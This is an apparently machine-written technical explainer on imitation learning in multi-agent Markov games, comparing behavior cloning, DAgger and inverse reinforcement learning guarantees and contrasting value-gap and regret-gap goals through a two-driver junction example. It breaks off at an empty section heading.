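# Imitation Learning in Multi-Agent Markov Games: Which Single-Agent Guarantees Carry Over to Joint Policies

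## Background: Markov games and single-agent imitation

Imitation learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from records of an expert's behavior. Engineers use it where good behavior is easier to demonstrate than to write down as a reward, as in driving or robotic grasping. Most of its theory concerns a single agent, but multi-agent imitation learning extends the problem to groups whose members affect one another. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, give the example of a routing app whose developer has records of the routes an earlier version recommended and wants a new version to coordinate drivers at least as well. Drivers, however, can ignore recommendations that do not suit them. Single-agent theory has no term for this because it involves no other agents who could do so.

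### A game with two drivers

A Markov game models several agents who act at the same time, over several steps, in an environment that their actions affect. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a starting state (possibly random), a transition rule, a reward function for each agent, and a horizon H, the number of steps. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state given the current state s and the joint action a, which combines all the agents' actions. The state and joint action also determine each agent's reward rᵢ(s, a). With a single agent, a Markov game reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning.

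Suppose that two commuters reach the same narrow junction every morning for H mornings, and that each of them either goes or waits. The rewards, driver 1's first, are:

| | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 goes | −1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Driver 1 waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has two states, "clean" until the first collision and "dented" afterward. Rewards are the same in both, but a policy can depend on the state, so it may prescribe different actions after a collision.

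A joint policy π gives, for each state, a probability distribution over joint actions. In a product policy the agents randomize independently, so π(a₁, a₂ | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) · π₂(a₂ | s). In a correlated policy their random choices are linked. For example, suppose that each morning a traffic light shows green to one of two drivers, chosen with equal probability, and red to the other. If each driver tossed a private fair coin instead, each would still go on half the mornings, and a record of either driver alone would look the same, but the two would collide with probability 1/4 each morning. No product policy can reproduce the light's behavior, because two independent drivers who each go half the time must sometimes go together.

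Tang and colleagues describe a correlated policy through a mediator, who draws a joint action and privately recommends to each agent its part. Each agent then decides whether to comply.

The value of a joint policy π to agent i, written Jᵢ(π), is the expected sum of that agent's rewards over the H steps. Under the light, each driver's value is H/2. Under the private coins, it is zero, because a driver's chance of crossing alone (1/4) offsets the chance of a collision.

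A second quantity, the occupancy measure, records how often a policy visits each state and takes each joint action there:

ρ(s, a) = (1/H) · Σₕ P(sₕ = s, aₕ = a)

Agent i's value is Jᵢ(π) = H · Σ ρ(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a), where ρ is the occupancy measure and the sum runs over all states and joint actions. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore give every agent the same payoff under any rewards, so an imitator who does not know the rewards can still aim to match the expert's payoff. With the light, the occupancy measure puts weight 1/2 on each of the two orderly crossings in the clean state and none on the dented state. With private coins, the drivers are still in the clean state on morning h with probability (3/4)^(h−1), which is about 7.5 percent by the tenth morning.

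Some papers instead use an infinite-horizon game with a discount factor γ < 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The effective horizon is then about 1/(1−γ), which corresponds to H in the finite-horizon setting.

### Best responses and equilibria

If driver 2's policy is fixed, driver 1 faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which driver 2 is part of the environment. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) write the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a as an average over the fixed player's actions b, Σ_b ν(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b), where ν is the fixed policy. A best response is any policy that maximizes the free player's value in that problem. The best response is to go against a driver who always waits and to wait against one who always goes. Against a driver who tosses a coin, going earns 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its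 expected value equals that of waiting and every policy is a best response.

A Nash equilibrium is a product policy in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others'. Such a policy is stable, but it can give the agents low values. The junction game has several equilibria. In one, driver 1 always goes and driver 2 always waits, which gives them values of H and 0 respectively. Swapping their roles gives another. In a third, both drivers choose by coin toss in both states, and each gets a value of 0. If policies may depend on the time step, taking turns is also an equilibrium, and it gives each driver H/2 when H is even.

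For a correlated policy, the definition must account for what an agent learns from its own recommendation. Tang and colleagues model a deviation as a map φᵢ from the state and agent i's recommended action to the action it takes, while the other agents follow their recommendations. A joint policy is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can raise its value with any such map, and an approximate one if no agent can raise it by more than a small amount. The traffic light meets this definition. A driver with green knows the other has red and will wait, so going earns 1 and waiting earns 0. A driver with red who goes anyway gets −1 instead of 0, and gains nothing later, provided the light keeps working in the dented state.

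Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, because when the drivers randomize independently, a driver's own recommendation carries no information about what the other will do. The converse is false, since the traffic light is a correlated equilibrium but not a product policy, and so cannot be a Nash equilibrium. On a single morning, no pair of independent choices gives both drivers the expected reward of 1/2 that they get with the light.

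### Three ways to imitate one expert

In the single-agent problem, the learner receives N trajectories from the expert π_E, each a sequence of H states and actions without rewards. The learner aims to find a policy π with a small shortfall J(π_E) − J(π). The expert need not be optimal.

Behavior cloning uses supervised learning on recorded state-action pairs to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. It requires neither a simulator nor further access to the expert. Its weakness is that the learner trains on states the expert visited but is tested on states its own policy reaches, and one early mistake can lead it to states the expert never visited.

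Inverse reinforcement learning imitates the expert indirectly, through a reward function. In the adversarial form, which matters most here, a discriminator searches for a reward function under which the expert outscores the learner by as much as possible. The learner then runs in the environment to improve its policy against that reward. These two steps repeat until no available reward function separates the expert from the learner by much. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2021) analyzes this as a two-player game and calls it matching reward moments, where a moment is the expected value of some function of states and actions. The method needs an environment to run in but needs no further input from the expert. Some users want the reward function itself, for instance to train a policy for a different environment.

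Querying the expert is the remaining option, and its standard algorithm is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It proceeds in rounds:

1. Collect trajectories from the expert and train a first policy on them.
2. Run the current policy and note the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
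4. Add the answers to all the data gathered so far and train a new policy on the whole.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best on validation data.

In early rounds, the expert can also act part of the time so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with irrelevant states. Over the rounds, the training data come to cover the states the learner reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.

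### The classical guarantees

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that cloning errors compound. If the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and per-step costs lie between 0 and 1, its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as εH². Swamy and colleagues proved a bound of order εH for reward-moment matching. For DAgger the bound is of order uεH, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

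| Method | What it needs beyond demonstrations | What ε measures | Payoff loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Nothing | Error rate in states the expert visits | εH² |
| Inverse reinforcement learning (reward moments) | An environment to run in | Average per-step mismatch under the worst reward | εH |
| DAgger | An environment and a queryable expert | Error rate in states the learner visits | uεH |

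The three ε's are different quantities, so the last column is not a ranking. In an example that Swamy and colleagues call CLIFF, an agent walks along an edge, and one wrong step leaves it at the bottom for the rest of the episode. Suppose the learner falls at the first step with probability εH and otherwise never errs. Its error rate averaged over the H steps of the expert's path is only ε, which is a good fit by the cloning measure, yet each fall adds about H to the loss, so the expected loss is about εH². A reward-matching discriminator also takes into account the time the learner spends at the bottom, where the expert never is, so the same policy has a mismatch of about εH per step. The learner must fall H times less often to reduce that mismatch to ε.

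In CLIFF, not even the expert can recover from a mistake, so u is about as large as H and DAgger's bound is again quadratic. In a companion example, LOOP, the expert returns to the right state after one step, so u is 1 and querying the expert gives a performance gap that grows linearly in H. Swamy and colleagues warn that when recovery is impossible, an error rate of κ in one badly placed state can produce a gap on the order of κH², even when the learner can query the expert. A small mismatch still guarantees a linear bound in that case, but making the mismatch that small may require a classification error that shrinks in proportion to 1/H.

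Reward matching also requires more computation than cloning, because the learner must optimize over whole trajectories and account for how early actions shape later states. In a tree of depth H where each of A actions leads to a new branch, there are A^H paths to search, whereas cloning chooses separately among A actions at each level, for A·H options in all.

### What log-loss cloning changed

For more than a decade the quadratic bound was the standard reason to prefer interactive methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the apparent gap came from the loss function and the analysis. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which chooses the policy that minimizes the sum of log(1/π(a | s)) over all recorded pairs. Practitioners already used it almost everywhere, including to train language models. For a deterministic expert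 that belongs to a finite policy class Π, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / N

where R is the range of the total payoff. H does not appear. If a task pays out once, at the end, R is a constant and longer episodes do not require more demonstrations. If every step pays up to 1, R equals H and the loss grows linearly.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, whose conversion from a per-step error rate to a payoff loss remains tight. Minimizing the log loss fits the distribution of entire trajectories, so Foster and colleagues could bound the share of trajectories on which the learner departs from the expert at any step. A departure reduces the payoff by at most R, however early it occurs, so the bound does not pick up a second factor of H.

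To avoid the quadratic rate, the policy class must contain the expert's policy, a requirement known as realizability. It must also share parameters across time steps, as a neural network does when it applies the same weights at every step. If the class uses a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows with H, and no offline method can avoid the quadratic rate. In experiments, Foster and colleagues found that the loss stayed flat as they lengthened a walking task and an Atari game, with total reward rescaled to a fixed range. The loss rose with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex policy.

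The bound is weaker for experts who randomize, as they normally do in games. Its leading term becomes √(σ² · log(|Π|/δ) / N), where σ² is the sum over steps of the expected squared difference between the value of the action the expert drew and the expert's average value in that state. In the worst case σ² is of order H², so learning anything useful takes on the order of H² trajectories. Foster and colleagues proved that queries cannot remove this worst case. The traffic light, viewed as one agent that picks both drivers' moves, has a much smaller σ². Each morning driver 1 gets 1 or 0 against an average of 1/2, so σ² is H/4, and the number of trajectories needed for a fixed total error grows only linearly with H.

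Their lower bounds also apply to interactive methods. Under realizability, and without further assumptions on the policy class, no algorithm that queries the expert improves on log-loss cloning in general. Queries do help when the policy has a separate rule for each step, in which case u replaces R in the bound.

### When interaction still helps

Practitioners nonetheless keep finding that interactive training outperforms cloning, notably in distillation, where a small language model learns from a larger one. Two 2026 papers, each sharing a co-author with the 2024 result, attribute this advantage to assumptions of the theorem that don't hold in practice.

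One of these is a clean expert. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that wants to match a good policy but sees only a corrupted version, which at each step follows a noise distribution with probability η. The number of trajectories needed to learn offline then grows with H as (1 − η)^−(H+2), and no offline method does better in general. With η at 0.1, that factor is about 240 for 50 steps and about 46,000 for 100. If the learner can query the same noisy expert in states it reaches itself, it needs only on the order of H² · log|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²) rounds, where ε is the tolerated loss. These rates assume that the learner knows the noise level and the noise distribution. For unknown noise, the paper gives guarantees only when the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is limited. In tests on modular addition and school-level math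 problems, the interactive method suggested by the theory clearly beat cloning under heavy noise and roughly tied with it when the expert was clean.

The other assumption is realizability, which means that the learner can represent the expert's policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the learner can represent the expert's value function, the expected future payoff of each action when the expert continues from there. The value function is often simpler than the policy because it ignores how the expert breaks ties between equally good actions. The paper's algorithm, OVI, learns from a number of expert queries that is polynomial in the horizon and otherwise depends only on the size of the value-function class. Offline, being able to represent the value function helps very little. The paper constructs two-step problems with just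 two candidate value functions in which any offline method needs a number of trajectories proportional to the number of states. Even with queries, knowing the reward function but not the expert's values is not enough. In four standard control tasks, cloning and DAgger did well when the learner's network was as wide as the expert's but got worse as it shrank, while OVI still did well at the smallest sizes.

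OVI achieves this by matching the expert's payoff without matching its behavior. In one synthetic test, its payoff converged to the expert's while the distance between their trajectory distributions did not change. Matching the payoff is enough for a single agent, but in a game, how much the other agents would gain by deviating depends on the behavior itself.

### Faster rates for inverse reinforcement learning

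Unlike cloning, inverse reinforcement learning has access to the environment, but for a long time its statistical guarantees were weaker, with error falling as 1/√N in the number of demonstrations N. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) improved this to 1/N for the entropy-regularized version, which adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, when the reward is a weighted sum of finitely many known features. The paper measures error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectory distribution and the learner's, minus the smallest divergence the reward class allows. The result holds even if no reward in the class explains the expert exactly, and it does not require the demonstrations to cover every state.

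They also found that the two approaches are more closely related than their procedures suggest. With unlimited data, entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning over a set of rewards is equivalent to maximum-likelihood cloning over the policies that those rewards induce. With finite data, the equivalence still holds if transitions are deterministic. The choice between them then depends largely on whether the reward or the policy is simpler. Learning the reward suits an expert who pursues a simple goal through complicated behavior, while cloning suits one whose behavior is easy to describe but doesn't optimize any reward in the class.

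Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, also counted the episodes the learner runs in the environment. Their algorithm keeps the policy close to a reference policy and penalizes large rewards in the discriminator. With N demonstrations, K episodes and the strength of both penalties held fixed, the gap in the regularized objective falls as 1/K + 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, even for randomizing experts and general function classes. To come within ε of a randomizing expert's unregularized payoff, the comparable methods that Zhou and colleagues list still need on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations and 1/ε² episodes in the worst case.

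## Choosing the goal: equal payoffs or no reason to deviate

The single-agent guarantees all bound one number, the expert's payoff minus the learner's. A joint policy gives every agent its own payoff, and some agents may be free to ignore the policy. Anyone who trains a joint policy from demonstrations therefore has to choose between two goals. One is that the agents do as well as under the expert's policy if they all comply. The other is that no agent has more reason to deviate than it had under the expert's policy.

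### Value gap, regret, regret gap and Nash gap

The value gap extends the single-agent shortfall to several agents. For an expert π_E and a learned policy π,

ValueGap(π) = maxᵢ [Jᵢ(π_E) − Jᵢ(π)]

The value gap is a maximum over agents, so it equals the loss of the agent who loses most. Suppose the expert in the junction game is the traffic light, and under the learned policy driver 1 always goes and driver 2 always waits. The two payoffs still add up to H, but driver 2's falls from H/2 to 0, so the value gap is H/2. If the value gap is zero or negative, no agent does worse than under the expert, as long as every agent follows the learned policy.

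Regret measures what an agent could gain by not complying. Write φᵢ∘π for the joint behavior that results when agent i alone applies the deviation φᵢ. Then

R(π) = maxᵢ max_φᵢ [Jᵢ(φᵢ∘π) − Jᵢ(π)]

Tang and colleagues let φᵢ range over a deviation class, the set of changes open to agent i. The class always includes plain obedience, so regret is never negative. If it includes every possible map, zero regret is the same thing as a correlated equilibrium. The regret gap compares the learned policy with the expert:

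RegretGap(π) = R(π) − R(π_E)

The Nash gap, or exploitability, applies to product policies. If π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except agent i,

NashGap(π) = maxᵢ max_πᵢ′ [Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(π)]

The Nash gap is the regret of a product policy when an agent may switch to any other policy, and its definition does not involve the expert. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) defines it as the most any agent could gain by switching. For two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, Freihaut and colleagues instead add up the two players' gains, as does *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025). If both players in a round of rock-paper-scissors always play rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so the Nash gap is 1 as a maximum and 2 as a sum. The sum is at most twice the maximum, so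 bounds from different papers can differ by up to a factor of two because of the definition alone.

With rewards between −1 and 1, the value gap and the Nash gap are both at most 2H, so a bound of order H guarantees almost nothing.

Four policies for the junction game show how payoff and regret can come apart:

| Joint policy | Driver 1's payoff | Driver 2's payoff | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | H/2 | H/2 | 0 |
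| Driver 1 always goes, driver 2 always waits | H | 0 | 0 |
| Private coins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both always wait | 0 | 0 | H |

### Obedient agents and agents with interests of their own

A company whose software controls every robot in its warehouse can aim for a small value gap. The robots have no interests of their own and will follow the joint policy, so the fleet is in effect a single agent.

In Tang and colleagues' routing example, by contrast, a busy driver may not comply when the app recommends a longer route. A zero value gap means that drivers would be at least as well off as under the old version if they all complied. But a driver considering a shortcut compares it with the recommended route, regardless of the old version's payoffs. The regret gap is the right measure here because it compares drivers' incentive to deviate under the new version with their incentive under the old one.

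In competitive games the value gap is weaker still. If two rock-paper-scissors players always play rock, they tie every round and get the same average payoff as they would at equilibrium. Their value gap relative to an equilibrium expert is zero, although either could win every round by switching to paper. Most theoretical work on such games therefore uses the Nash gap.

According to Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, there is agreement in the literature that learning an approximate equilibrium from expert data is significantly harder than recovering the expert's value. A developer who actually controls all the agents has little reason to take on the harder problem of making the joint policy robust to deviations.

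### With one agent, the best payoff cancels

For a single agent the choice of goal makes no difference. With nobody else in the environment, deviating from a policy simply means following another policy. An agent that may deviate in any way can ignore its recommendations altogether and earn J*, the best payoff the environment allows. Its regret is therefore J* − J(π) under the learned policy and J* − J(π_E) under the expert's. Subtracting one from the other gives

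RegretGap(π) = [J* − J(π)] − [J* − J(π_E)] = J(π_E) − J(π) = ValueGap(π)

If the best possible payoff, J*, is 10, the expert earns 8 and the learner earns 7, their regrets are 2 and 3, so the gap in payoff and the gap in regret are both 1. J* cancels because it depends only on the environment. Tang and colleagues include this proof to show why single-agent theory did not need a separate notion of regret.

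### With several agents, it depends on what the others learned

In a game, the other agents' policies are part of each agent's environment. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti et al., 2021) calls the resulting single-agent problem the induced MDP (Markov decision process). If the other agents learn policies that differ from the experts', agent i faces a different induced MDP, and the best payoff it can achieve may also differ.

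Let Bᵢ(π) be the most that agent i can earn by deviating while the others follow π. Its incentive to deviate is Bᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π) under the learned policy and Bᵢ(π_E) − Jᵢ(π_E) under the expert's. The difference between the two is

[Bᵢ(π) − Bᵢ(π_E)] + [Jᵢ(π_E) − Jᵢ(π)]

The second bracket is agent i's loss of payoff, which the value gap controls. The first bracket is the change in the agent's best payoff. With one agent, both terms in that bracket equal J*, so the bracket is zero.

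In the junction game, driver 1 can earn up to H against a driver who always waits, but no more than 0 against one who always goes or one who tosses a coin. Suppose that under the expert policy each driver tosses a private coin, and under the learned policy both always wait. Each driver earns 0 under both policies, so the value gap is 0. But the best payoff driver 1 could get against driver 2 rises from 0 to H, because driver 2 now always waits, so the regret gap is H.

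Tang and colleagues make the same split for one deviation φᵢ at a time. The first bracket becomes Jᵢ(φᵢ∘π) − Jᵢ(φᵢ∘π_E), the difference between learner and expert while agent i is deviating. A deviation can take the agents to states that the demonstrations never include, and there the difference depends on what the expert would have recommended to the other agents. So even a learner that reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly can have a regret gap of order H.

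### Regret without knowing the rewards

All these quantities depend on rewards that the imitator does not observe. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, faced this problem when they introduced the regret goal for one-shot games, in which the agents act once and there are no states. They assumed that each player's utility is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights w. For commuters choosing routes, the features might be travel time, distance, fuel and time spent standing in traffic. Since any weights might be the true ones, they required that the predicted distribution σ̂ over joint actions satisfy

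Regret(σ̂ | w) ≤ Regret(σ | w) for every w

where σ is the players' true behavior. They called this condition strong rationality. They assumed that players prefer joint behavior with lower regret, and showed that under this assumption an imitator who knows nothing about w cannot safely ask for less. If the condition fails for some w, then players with those weights would prefer the original behavior to the imitation.

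The condition covers infinitely many weight vectors w, but it reduces to a finite set of constraints. Each deviation changes a player's expected features by some vector. Waugh and colleagues require every such vector under the prediction to be a weighted average of the vectors that deviations produce under the observed behavior. For any w, the gain from deviating under the prediction is then the same weighted average of the gains under the observed behavior, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Many distributions usually satisfy the constraints, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy.

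The method needs good estimates of these vectors but not of the full joint distribution, so the number of observations it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of deviations and features. In a simulation with seven drivers, four routes each and more than 16,000 possible outcomes, the method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. A direct estimate of the joint distribution became more accurate than the method only after about 10,000. The learned preferences also carried over to altered games. When a new highway was added, the method's prediction error (log loss) was 3.09, compared with 4.18 for a logistic model and about 2.7 for the true distribution.

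Fu and colleagues later formulated the strong rationality condition for Markov games. They proved that their own method satisfies it, but only if players cannot influence one another's dynamics, and they acknowledged that this is rarely true in a Markov game. Tang and colleagues then made the regret gap the learning goal for Markov games in general and worked out how it relates to the value gap. The extension from one-shot games is substantive because a deviation in a Markov game changes which states the group will face next, as well as the payoffs.

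### When a zero regret gap also equalizes payoffs

Tang and colleagues proved that if the reward and deviation classes are complete, the value gap is zero whenever the largest regret gap over all rewards in the class is zero. A complete reward class contains every function from states and joint actions to numbers between −1 and 1, and a complete deviation class contains every map from a state and a recommended action to an action.

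The proof tests one state and joint action at a time:

1. Choose a state s and a joint action a. Let every agent lose 1 whenever the group takes a in s, and let all other rewards be 0.
2. If everyone complies with π, each agent's expected payoff is −H·ρ(s, a), where ρ is the occupancy measure of π.
3. An agent can avoid the penalty by choosing something else whenever π recommends its part of a in s. It then gets 0, the highest payoff possible under these rewards. The regret of π is therefore H·ρ(s, a).
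4. By the same reasoning, the expert's regret is H·ρ_E(s, a). Since the regret gap is not positive, ρ(s, a) ≤ ρ_E(s, a).
5. This holds for every state and joint action. Both occupancy measures sum to 1, so they must be equal everywhere.

Equal occupancy measures mean equal payoffs, so the value gap is zero too.

The argument weakens quickly when the regret gap is small instead of zero. If the gap is at most δ for every reward function, then ρ(s, a) can exceed ρ_E(s, a) by up to δ/H for each pair of state and joint action. Summing over all pairs bounds the value gap only by 2δ times the number of pairs, which is very large in most practical games.

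The junction game shows why the reward class matters. Under the game's actual rewards, the regret gap between the traffic light and the private coins is zero, although each driver earns H/2 less with the coins. Suppose the only reward were instead a penalty of 1 for each driver when both go in the clean state. With private coins, the drivers would incur this penalty with probability 1 − (3/4)^H, or about 94 percent over ten mornings. A driver could avoid it by always waiting in the clean state, so the regret would be about 0.94, compared with 0 under the light. An imitator who must keep the regret gap at zero for all rewards therefore could not replace the light with coins.

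The usefulness of the regret gap also depends on the deviation class. If the agents can only obey, every policy has zero regret under all rewards, so a zero regret gap is uninformative.

### A game with two equilibria

To show that the implication can fail when the rewards are fixed, Tang and colleagues use a one-shot game in which two players each choose A or B:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
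|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each player gets 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. Neither player gains by switching alone from a matching choice, so both matching outcomes are equilibria with zero regret. Suppose the expert has both players choose B and the learner has both choose A. The regret gap is 0 − 0 = 0, but the value gap is 2 − 1 = 1. If the roles are reversed, the regret gap is still 0 and the value gap is −1, so the players do better under the learner than under the expert.

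In a third equilibrium, each player independently chooses A with probability 2/3. Choosing A then earns 2/3 · 1 = 2/3 on average, and choosing B earns 1/3 · 2 = 2/3, so neither player gains by changing. A learner that settles on this equilibrium when the expert plays B has a value gap of 4/3 and, again, no regret gap.

A wider reward class would reveal the difference. If the players instead lose 1 when both choose A, the learner that always plays A has a regret of 1 and the expert that always plays B has none.

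In practice an imitator may want to rule out most reward functions, such as those under which commuters enjoy traffic jams. But the narrower the class, the less a zero regret gap guarantees about payoffs. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) noted in *Computational Rationalization*, a longer version of their work, that strong rationality does not preserve social welfare, the players' total utility. They therefore added a second requirement, that each player's expected features match those in the demonstrations, which keeps every player's payoff unchanged for all weights w. This requirement would be redundant if each outcome had its own feature, because the penalty argument would already force the prediction to equal the demonstrated distribution. But when there are only a few features, such as travel time and fuel, a developer who cares about both stability and payoffs has to impose both requirements.

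### If the expert is at equilibrium, and if not

The learned policy's regret is the expert's regret plus the regret gap. If no agent can gain more than δ₁ by deviating from the expert and the regret gap is at most δ₂, then no agent can gain more than δ₁ + δ₂ by deviating from the learned policy. So when the expert is an approximate correlated equilibrium, a small regret gap ensures that the learned policy is one too (as Tang and colleagues point out), but a small value gap does not.

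When both policies are product policies and the expert is an exact Nash equilibrium, the expert's regret is zero. If agents may deviate to any policy, the regret gap then equals the Nash gap, so papers that assume a Nash expert can work with the Nash gap alone. An imitation of independent players may itself be correlated, but this does little harm in one-shot, two-player constant-sum games. Waugh and colleagues proved that if the demonstrations in such games come from an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, having each player independently follow their marginal strategy from a strongly rational prediction gives a 2ε-approximate Nash equilibrium.

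Real experts may not be at equilibrium. Consider a traffic light that shows red to both drivers on half of all mornings and otherwise shows green to one of them, chosen at random. Each driver who complies earns H/4. A driver who also goes on red crosses alone on another half of the mornings and collides on a quarter of them, earning an average of 1/4 more per morning than by complying. The light's regret is therefore H/4. An exact copy of the light has a value gap and a regret gap of zero, even though drivers still gain by running red lights.

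The value gap means the same thing whether or not the expert is at equilibrium, because it compares only what compliant agents receive. A zero regret gap means that the most an agent can gain by deviating is no larger than under the expert's policy, which may still be large. Waugh and colleagues explicitly do not assume that the demonstrators have low regret. For product policies, a perfect copy has the same Nash gap as the expert, so an imitator that sticks to the demonstrations cannot reach a gap of zero unless the expert is at equilibrium. Departing from the demonstrations is risky without knowledge of the rewards because, by the penalty argument, any policy with a different occupancy measure has more regret than the expert under some reward function.

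When the expert has positive regret, the regret gap can also be zero even though an agent has a new reason to deviate, because the gap subtracts one maximum over agents from another. For example, if driver 1 could gain 5 by deviating from the expert policy and driver 2 could gain nothing, but each could gain 5 by deviating from the learned policy, the regret gap is zero even though driver 2 now has a reason to deviate. Waugh and colleagues describe a stricter version of their constraints that compares each deviation only with deviations by the same player, so no player's regret can exceed that player's regret under the demonstrated behavior.

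## Cloning the agents' joint behavior

If the agents will follow whatever policy they receive, the right goal is to reduce the value gap, and the simplest way to do that is to run behavior cloning on the group as if it were one agent. Tang and colleagues call this joint behavior cloning, or J-BC. Its bound on lost payoff has the same formula as in the single-agent case for any number of agents, but the number of agents does affect how many demonstrations the learner needs. Cloning each agent separately usually takes far fewer demonstrations, but it loses any correlation between the agents' choices.

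### Fitting a joint policy

J-BC starts from N recorded trajectories, each listing the state and the joint action at every step. From there it is ordinary supervised learning:

1. Choose a class of joint policies. This could be a table with a row for every state and a column for every joint action, or a neural network that takes a state and outputs a distribution over joint actions.
2. Write down the probability of each recorded trajectory under a candidate policy π. This is the probability of the starting state, multiplied at every step by π(aₕ | sₕ) and by the probability of the next state.
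3. Pick the policy that makes the whole dataset most probable.

The transition probabilities are the same for every candidate, so they do not affect the choice and the learner needs no model of the game. Step 3 amounts to maximizing the sum of log π(aₕ | sₕ) over all recorded steps, which is log-loss cloning with joint actions as the labels.

For a table, the solution is a matter of counting:

π̂(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s)

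Here N(s) is the number of recorded visits to state s, and N(s, a) is the number of those visits with joint action a. If a state is missing from the data, every policy fits equally well there, and all actions are usually given the same probability. Freihaut and colleagues state this formula for each player's own actions, and J-BC applies it to joint actions.

Suppose the data cover 100 mornings at the junction, and the traffic light gave green to driver 1 on 52 of them and to driver 2 on 48. In the clean state, the table gives probability 0.52 to "driver 1 goes, driver 2 waits", 0.48 to the reverse, and 0 to the other two combinations. The dented state never occurs in the data, so there the table gives each of the four combinations probability 1/4, just as if the drivers used private coins.

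### From copying errors to lost payoff

The bound on the value gap depends on how closely the learner copies the expert, measured by total variation distance. In a given state, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' joint action probabilities. If the expert is deterministic, it equals the probability that the learner picks a different joint action. Let ε be the average distance over the H steps, in the states that the expert visits, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 instead, the bound doubles.

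The central tool is the performance difference lemma, which breaks the payoff gap between two policies into one-step differences. The lemma uses Qᵢ,ₕ(s, a), which is agent i's expected payoff from step h onward if the group takes joint action a in state s and then follows the learned policy π.

1. Let Wₕ be agent i's expected total payoff when the group follows the expert for the first h steps and the learner for the rest. Then W₀ is Jᵢ(π), and W_H is Jᵢ(π_E).
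2. The payoff gap is therefore the sum of the differences Wₕ − Wₕ₋₁ for h from 1 to H.
3. Each difference compares two runs that follow the expert up to step h and the learner after it. They differ only in which policy chooses the joint action at step h itself, so

   Wₕ − Wₕ₋₁ = E[Σₐ (π_E(a | s) − π(a | s)) · Qᵢ,ₕ(s, a)]

   where the expectation is over the states that the expert reaches at step h. Adding up these terms gives the lemma.
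4. At most H rewards remain at any step, so Qᵢ,ₕ lies between 0 and H. Changing from one policy to another at total variation distance d can therefore change the average of Qᵢ,ₕ by at most d·H.
5. The average distances at the H steps add up to Hε. Multiplying by H gives

   Jᵢ(π_E) − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εH²

With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound on the lost payoff is 0.001 · 100² = 10, out of a largest possible payoff of 100. The bound contains H² because the learner departs from the expert with probability at most εH = 0.1 over the 100 steps, and a departure can reduce the payoff by up to H = 100. If the task becomes twice as long and ε stays the same, the bound rises to 40 out of 200. At ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the bound equals the largest possible payoff, so it guarantees nothing.

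The lemma also holds with the two policies swapped. The states then come from the learner and the future payoffs from the expert, which yields DAgger's bound of uεH. Cloning cannot use this version, because with demonstrations alone, the learner's errors can be measured only in states the expert visits.

### Why the number of agents drops out

The five steps hold whether a joint action is one agent's choice or five agents' choices, independent or linked, because the proof only sums over the possible values of a. Tang and colleagues therefore prove the multi-agent bound in a few lines. They fix an agent i and treat the game as a single-agent problem in which one decision maker picks the joint action and receives agent i's reward, so the single-agent proof applies. The learned policy and its ε are the same whichever agent's reward is used, so every agent's loss and the value gap are at most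 εH².

The proof does require everyone to follow the learned policy. Regret bounds for cloning also depend on coverage, as Freihaut and colleagues showed.

The quadratic growth can occur. Suppose a neural network has learned the traffic light almost perfectly, but on each clean morning it sends both drivers into the junction with probability 0.001, so ε = 0.001. It has no data on what to do after a collision, so the drivers then behave as if they had private coins. Over 100 mornings, each driver loses about 2.5 of the 50 that the light would have given, mostly because of the mornings after a collision. Doubling the horizon to 200 mornings nearly quadruples the loss, to about 9.6 out of 100.

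A group that acts as one agent also inherits the log-loss bounds of Foster and colleagues. Under their conditions for deterministic experts, J-BC's loss grows only linearly with H. Tang and colleagues, citing Swamy and colleagues, are therefore too pessimistic about these experts when they describe quadratic growth as unavoidable for any offline method.

### How joint actions multiply

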